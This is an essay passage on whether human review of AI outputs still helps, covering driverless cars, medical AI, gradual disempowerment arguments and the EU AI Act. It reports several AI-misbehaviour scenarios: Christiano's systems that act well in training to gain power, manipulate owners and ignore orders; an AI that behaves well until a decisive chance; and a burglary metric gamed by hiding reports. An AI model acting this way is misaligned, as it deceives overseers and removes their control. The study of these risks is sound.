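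The decade is about right for tournament games. In correspondence chess, people were still finding winning ideas nearly twenty years after León, so the length of the era depended heavily on how much time the human had.

A commenter called norswap objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to the whole range of human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either, back when they liked the conclusion. This is a fair complaint about their consistency, but it doesn't answer norswap, because their misuse of the analogy doesn't make it sound. If chess is a poor guide to other kinds of work, it supports neither the hopeful forecast nor the gloomy one.

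The strongest part of the objection concerns how chess engines got better. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, so engineers can measure even tiny improvements and see whether a human partner helps. Nobody can play out a contract dispute or a company's ten-year strategy millions of times.

Software is somewhere in between. In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that software was already in its "centaur phase" and that the phase might be very brief. Tests give programmers a clear result, much as a chess game does, so human checking could disappear from parts of the job as it did in chess. This may already have happened to the approval of single commands, since human testers added almost nothing to the automated check in Anthropic's experiment. But tests can't show whether a company has asked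 for the right program, and users still reject many of the plans that Claude Code shows them.

### Why Google took the driver out

Google's car project removed its human checkers for a different reason, which was that they could not be relied on to watch the road. In the autumn of 2012 it lent self-driving cars to employees for their motorway commute. Google reported three years later that it had told them the technology was at an early stage, and that they had signed a promise to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera was recording them. One employee still turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat with the car travelling at 65 miles an hour.

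Google concluded that people trust a machine as soon as they see it work, and that a person who has stopped paying attention can't take over in a second or two. It stopped developing a car for ordinary drivers to supervise and set out to build one that needed no driver. The drivers' inattention was the kind of neglect that Parasuraman and colleagues had seen in their flight simulator. An attentive driver could have prevented crashes in 2012, but Google had no way to keep drivers attentive.

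The decision applied only to customers at first, and paid test drivers stayed in the cars for years before it was extended to everyone. Professional supervisors can also lose attention. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator assigned to monitor it was distracted by a phone.

### Waymo's record

The Google project became Waymo. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

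At that level, even an attentive supervisor could do harm. Suppose a human took over for a tenth of the miles and drove them at the ordinary human crash rate. Those miles would produce 10 crashes and the rest 16.2, for a total of 26.2. To get back to 18, the supervisor would have to prevent about half of the crashes in the remaining miles. This calculation understates the value of a supervisor who takes over only when the car is about to make a mistake, but picking those moments is much like the task that the chess expert found so hard in *Modeling the Centaur*.

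The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer is much stronger for injuries than for deaths. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three used in Lijo's audits, a car would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that it had a lower death rate. Waymo has only now driven that many miles, and its software has changed many times over those miles.

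Crash totals also leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says there were no collisions or injuries, so the incidents would not appear in a table of injury crashes, but police officers saw them.

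The response was also narrower than a human supervisor's could have been. The cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where their record was good, and stopped driving in places where their record was in doubt.

People still check driverless cars, but hardly anybody checks a particular turn or lane change before the car makes it. Remote staff help when a car signals that it can't interpret a scene, but it sends no signal if it fails to detect the problem. State regulators decide where the cars may go, and federal officials collect crash reports and oversee recalls, including two that Waymo issued on a single day in late 2026. Insurers, researchers and journalists review the crash totals.

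### An AI that diagnoses better than doctors

Medicine now has evidence that an AI can outperform doctors on their own, and much less evidence about what a doctor's review adds to it. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, in which they asked questions and ordered tests before they settled on a diagnosis:

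| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases. The lead on the emergency cases matters more for everyday care, because a generalist would normally refer the journal's very hard cases to a specialist.

A simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. A case file contains a clear answer to every question, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, hide a drinking habit or describe chest pain as indigestion. A doctor who sees the patient can also notice things they hadn't thought to ask about, such as a frightened look or an odd walk. Every patient in a set of diagnostic puzzles has something to diagnose, but many people in a waiting room will get better on their own, and their main risk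 is an unnecessary test.

The study compared an AI with doctors, so it doesn't show whether having a doctor review the AI's diagnoses would improve them. The earlier rule for reviewers gives a rough idea. MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of the hard cases. If doctors could correct 36% of those errors, their usual success rate on such cases, they would fix about six diagnoses in every 100. But review would lower overall accuracy if they also overruled more than about 7% of the AI's correct diagnoses. On the emergency cases, that threshold is about 12%.

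Both limits are probably too generous, since the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for doctors. But a doctor who disagrees with the AI can order another test before changing anything, and that test wouldn't usually overturn a correct diagnosis. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to the AI alone or to the AI with a doctor's review. Hospitals would have to run it soon, because the Polish colonoscopy study suggested that reviewers might get out of practice, which would make their review look less valuable than it once was.

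### A review with an end date

Utah has tried to decide in advance when a doctor's review should end. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines that patients already take. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew medicines in that class without a doctor's prior approval. The pilot excluded some riskier drugs, including those for pain and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

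Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and many patients go without medicine because they can't get an appointment in time. The rule also avoids the gradual neglect that happened with Google's commuters. Reviewers know that their work has a purpose and will end, and the state has to specify how much evidence is enough.

But 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare, dangerous errors. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That may be good enough if the errors are harmless. But if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, perhaps because the patient's kidneys have got worse since the last blood test, there is a 78% chance that none of the 250 would be dangerous. The state would then end the review, and the next 100,000 renewals would include about 100 dangerous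 ones.

More reviews before the deadline would help only up to a point, since by Lijo's arithmetic it takes 3,000 reviews without an error to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. After the deadline, safety depends on whether anyone notices the harm, which is much harder than with cars. A crash is immediate and usually leads to a police report. A patient on the wrong dose may fall ill weeks later at home, and since the patient was already ill, the family and the doctor may not suspect that the renewal caused the illness.

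Suppose 2% of patients on a drug normally go into hospital each year, and AI renewals raise this to 2.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 80,000 patients with AI renewals and another 80,000 without. A state would need good linked records, or a very large pilot, to learn that AI renewals were harming patients.

### Checking totals instead of outputs

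In driving, and in Utah's plan, people stop approving each output and monitor overall results instead. Chess engine developers already do this when they run thousands of games to test whether a change helped. Software companies are moving the same way, reading fewer changes and tracking how many they later have to undo. This avoids many of the problems that arise when people review an AI that is usually right. Nobody has to stay alert for an error that comes once in a thousand outputs, and analysts don't need to be able to do the work themselves, since counting crashes, for example, doesn't require knowing how to drive.

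Using a track record to decide when to reduce human checking works only if failures are frequent enough to count, visible enough to record, and survivable, so that people can learn from early ones and correct the system. Lost chess games meet all three conditions. Injury crashes nearly do, though some of the people in them die or are severely hurt. Many medical errors are frequent but hard to see. A flaw in an AI that runs a power grid might cause no frequent or visible failures before a serious one, which might not be survivable.

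Totals also describe past performance, which may not continue. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet can receive the same faulty update on the same night, and last year's 270 million miles would be little help in predicting the effects. For a more capable system, totals are informative only if it behaves the same way when the stakes change. A chess engine has no reason to play well for a thousand games in order to lose the most important one, but an AI with goals of its own might have reason to behave well until it had a single decisive opportunity to pursue them, and its record up to that point would be perfect.

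*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that a laboratory could let an AI choose routine experiments by itself and reserve hazardous or irreversible ones for human approval. That arrangement fits these limits better than one rule for all experiments. Because irreversible experiments don't produce the many small failures that can be counted in routine work, someone who can tell a safe proposal from a dangerous one has to examine each of them beforehand.

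## Whether people become spectators, and whether law can prevent it

A person can examine every proposal an AI makes and still have no effect on what happens. Suppose a health minister has to decide which of a region's hospitals to close. One AI system draws up three plans and forecasts how each would affect waiting times, and another reviews the forecasts. The minister reads everything, asks some questions and signs the plan the AI recommends. The minister has the legal power to refuse, but has no other source of plans, figures or assessments.

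This is a precise version of the worry that people will become spectators, as Levy put it. People keep their formal authority, but AI systems supply the options, the evidence and the assessments, so human approval no longer changes the outcome. The minister is a spectator if a replacement with very different priorities would end up closing the same hospitals.

Someone who stops checking individual outputs isn't necessarily a spectator in this sense. A passenger in a driverless car doesn't control lane changes but still chooses the destination. The worry is that people could lose that choice too, while still pressing a button to confirm a destination they didn't choose.

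### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano described one way people could become spectators in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems improve through trial and error, which works best for goals with quick, measurable results. For example, a campaign can measure whether a message persuades Bob to vote for Alice much more easily than whether it helps him work out if he should. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster at goals that are easy to measure than at goals that are hard to measure.

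For example, suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and residents report 60% of them. The mayor asks an AI system to cut reported burglaries from 6,000 to 4,800. It could recommend measures that prevent 2,000 burglaries, or make the reporting form so tedious that residents report only 48%. Changing the form would be cheaper, and the mayor would see 4,800 reported burglaries either way.

People can fix problems like this for a while. The city could survey residents about crimes they never reported, but the survey would then become a target too. Christiano worries that finding the flaws in each new measure will eventually become too hard for people, and that they will hand that job to AI as well. Investors, for instance, would still own companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had an impact. There might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things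 had gone wrong.

Wen and colleagues' experiment showed this on a small scale, when training on the approval of poorly informed judges produced more convincing wrong answers. But the later criticism of their setup applies here too, because an AI with enough information to do the job properly may be less likely to fake it.

The post also describes a more abrupt ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well during training because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Military leaders might one day give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

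In the discussion under the post, Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he said, the slow phase might last only about a year before an outright takeover. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow phase was stable at all. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, while people who could no longer do so would soon lose everything else. His hopeful case depends on people being able to tell which AI is trustworthy, so some form of checking would have to survive.

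### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions serve people. One is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People may underestimate how much being needed protects them because they have never lived without that protection.

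AI could weaken both. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halved wages and spending would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and people's share fell to 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

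Elections could continue in such a state, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Oversight boards would need more AI to understand what those systems had done.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people out of poverty, but they would then depend on the government far more than it depended on them.

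The comparison with oil states is suggestive, though Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich from oil, and it remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't infer from Norway what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas in reality people who feel they are losing control form movements, elect different leaders and sometimes rebel. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that countries which held back would fall behind. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so their paper describes a plausible danger and gives little idea of how likely it is.

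### How capable the AI would have to be

The two arguments share several steps, which require very different levels of AI:

| Step | AI that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Organisations give AI work that people used to do | Today's AI, where it is cheap and good enough |
| Measures replace the goals they stood for | None, though better AI widens the gap |
| People can't judge the options and evidence | Today's AI, if it produces too much to read or people lose their skills |
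| Institutions no longer need people's work, taxes or loyalty | AI and robots that can do nearly every job more cheaply than people |
| People try to regain control and fail | Possibly AI at about human level if people are divided, but probably superintelligence if they are united |

With the AI of 2026, the minister could become a spectator. But voters could replace the minister, and a newspaper or an opposition party could pay for its own analysis of the hospitals. People have ways to make the government listen as long as it needs them.

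A permanent loss of control across a whole society would take much more. Kulveit and colleagues are right that many small advances could cause it without a sudden leap in ability, but those advances would have to add up to AI that can replace almost everyone. Whether that AI is superintelligent matters most if people notice what has happened and agree to reverse it. They would have a good chance of succeeding against AI no more capable than themselves, unless it already ran the police and the army.

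### Conversations that weaken judgment

Some people hand over their judgment without pressure from an employer or a government. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality, push them towards value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

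Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude wrote an entire message to someone in the user's life, and the user appeared to send it word for word. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on a person it knew only from the user's description.

Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to weaken their judgment. This is the gap Christiano described between a goal that is easy to measure (a satisfied user) and one that is harder to measure (a user who thinks clearly). A developer who trained a model only to earn high ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

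The study covered one company's chatbot. It measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't show what happened to users afterwards. It is good evidence that today's AI can weaken people's judgment, but a rate below one in a thousand is far too low to mean that most people have become spectators. The study also found that such conversations had become more common over time, so the rate is worth measuring again.

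### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against this kind of forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the benefits still hardly showed in productivity figures.

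They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful about what they delegate. Judges have been cautious too, and hardly any of the federal judges surveyed had used AI to draft documents for filing.

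Adoption isn't slow everywhere, though. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI was writing most pull requests within a year of the order to double output. Programmers already worked on computers and could test the results quickly, so they had little to redesign.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that people can control a system without being as intelligent as it is, because they can limit its power. They borrow methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving an AI access only to the files it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing a circuit breaker that stops it when losses pass a set amount. If a bank's separate payment system refuses any transfer above £10,000, it refuses a superintelligent AI's transfer too. To move more, the AI would have to find a flaw in the payment system, split the money into smaller transfers or persuade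 somebody to raise the limit.

Persuasion is therefore important to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The forecasting prediction has held so far, but the professionals led by 20 points as recently as spring 2025.

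Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the pessimists about human approval. They say a person who has to approve every AI action either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rather have people audit systems, watch for unusual behaviour and specify what the AI should do, and they expect these tasks to make up a growing part of human work.

### Replies to the normal-technology view

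Slow adoption doesn't refute a prediction of gradual disempowerment. It gives people more time to respond, which helps only if they use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought about. Electricity took decades to spread, but unlike AI, it couldn't advise people on decisions such as which hospitals to close.

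*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan, in an interview, described a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Those executives sound like spectators. Narayanan could reply that they would still set the company's goals and could stop taking the advice. That is a fair answer as long as they can tell good advice from bad and can ignore it without losing out to competitors.

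The two sides disagree most about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to cut corners have been common in history, and that regulation ended them in meatpacking, aviation and other industries. They also note that Waymo, known for being careful, outlasted more reckless rivals. But regulators in those industries could point to contaminated meat and crashed aircraft. If a company's directors no longer make any real decisions, but its customers are happy and its profits are rising, the harm a regulator could point to is much less obvious.

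Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it works differently. This is a large gap, since soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the essay and agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but he is far more worried about AI's dangers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that the arguments about jobs and dangers are separate. They base their argument about misuse on society's ability to build better defences, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

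The essay also doesn't cover what comes after the advanced AI it describes, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that even a self-improving AI would run into external limits, such as laws and the need for real-world trials. That is a good reason to maintain those limits, but it doesn't guarantee that people would maintain them against a system much better than they are at finding ways around them.

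### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent legal attempt to keep people involved. It has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing.

Article 14 mainly applies to the companies that develop these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

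Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how each system performs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. She also complains that nobody says how to comply with the rules or enforce them. This is a little unfair, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of such duties. But a regulator can't easily fine a company for ineffective oversight without a way to measure whether the oversight works.

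The articles contain even less about how overseers stay competent. They set no minimum amount of practice without the AI, no regular test, and no share of errors that an overseer must be able to find. A US pilot has to make three landings every 90 days, but a hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist in 2027 and never again check how well she reads a scan by herself. Article 26 arguably requires her to stay competent for as long as she does the job, but it would be hard to prove that she no longer was.

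Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Stein's office worker knew that chatbots make mistakes and sent the email anyway. McClune gives a more striking example. OpenAI employed contractors to grade its models' answers, and although they presumably knew the risks, 404 Media reported that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A law that makes a named person responsible for a decision can't easily make that person think it through.

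### Ben Green's objection

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks duties like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests people usually can't. The promise of human review then makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the reviewer.

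Suppose a welfare agency's AI wrongly accuses 5,000 people of fraud, and human reviewers, who have two minutes for each case, clear 500 of them. If the agency got permission to use the AI only because it promised human review, that promise helped cause the other 4,500 false accusations, so the 500 cleared cases make human oversight look more successful than it was. The remaining accusations may also be harder to challenge, because the agency can truthfully say that a person looked at each case.

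Green would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and reject the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But the process would be slow, and it would need to compare the algorithm fairly with staff working without one, who also make false accusations.

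His article came out before ChatGPT and concerns governments, so it doesn't settle what a company should do with a modern AI system. But later evidence has mostly supported his doubts about reviewers. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, although they were free to refuse it.

### Oversight that can be tested

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) partly answer Green in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. They propose to remedy this by spelling out what an overseer needs, so that an organisation can find out what is missing.

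To notice a problem, overseers need the right information, and they have to spot the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To do something about it, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help in the time available. A radiologist who sees that an AI has missed a bleed can correct the report but can't retrain the AI, so she also needs a way to alert someone who can. Gaube and colleagues therefore want at least three layers of oversight, for individual outputs, long-term performance and compliance with the law, although the same person can have a role in more than one.

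They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, two people shared responsibility for oversight, and the exercise revealed that each might leave it to the other, which is useful to learn before the system starts rejecting applicants. But the researchers tested whether people could fill in the template, not whether the resulting oversight caught more errors.

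Gaube and colleagues also recognise that overseers may lose their expertise by relying on AI, and that real-time oversight may be impossible when many AI systems interact. They don't say what should happen then. Green's rule would answer that question by not letting an organisation count its overseers as a safeguard unless it can show that they are able to do the job. Otherwise, the organisation would have to rely on other controls, such as limits on what the system can do, or not use the system.

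Kulveit and colleagues think mandatory oversight will mostly be a stopgap. The more money companies lose by keeping people involved, the harder they will try to evade the rules, and countries with strict rules may fall behind those without. A stopgap is still worth having if people use the time to develop something better, but the EU's oversight requirements have not yet taken effect.

### Telling influence from ceremony

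A regulator who wants to know whether reviewers have any influence could start by counting how often they overturn the AI. The count means little by itself, though. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong:

| Reviewer | Decisions overturned | Rightly overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | – | 50 |
| Overturns at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | about 95 |
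| Reads carefully | 50 | 35 | 30 |

The random reviewer nearly doubles the errors, while the careful reviewer cuts them by 40%, even though both overturn the same number of decisions. With yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right. If the AI were right 999 times out of 1,000, even an excellent reviewer would overturn almost no decisions.

To find out whether reversals are right, an organisation could give a sample of cases to independent experts who don't know what the AI or the reviewer decided. The sample should include approved cases, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed. It takes about 50 reversals to reliably tell a reviewer who is right 70% of the time from one who is right half the time. If reviewers overturn one decision in 1,000, collecting that many takes 50,000 decisions. Once the AI is better than the experts,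 their opinion can no longer settle who was right, so the organisation has to wait for real outcomes or plant errors with known answers.

Accuracy is the wrong test for the minister, since there may be no correct choice of hospital to close. A better test is to have officials write down their priorities before they see the AI's plans. One group might care most about rural patients and another about waiting times in the city. If both groups end up with the same plan, either it is the best on both counts or the officials' priorities made no difference. Someone could then ask for a plan the AI didn't offer, with figures from an independent source, and see whether it is seriously considered.

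Officials also need to be able to stop using an AI system. If a hospital can't admit patients without its system, the stop button that Article 14 requires is of little use. Regular drills with the system switched off would show how long the hospital could manage without it, and would give staff some of the practice that the Act doesn't require.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. These would be useful warnings, but they are better measures of how much people delegate than of how much influence people keep. A board could leave 95% of its decisions to AI and still control the company if the other 5% set its direction. For a democracy, a more informative test would be whether policy changes when voters elect a party with different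 aims.

Some of the data for such tests will exist anyway, because Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In many systems these logs would show how often people reversed a decision, but somebody would still have to pay the independent experts to judge whether the reversals were right.
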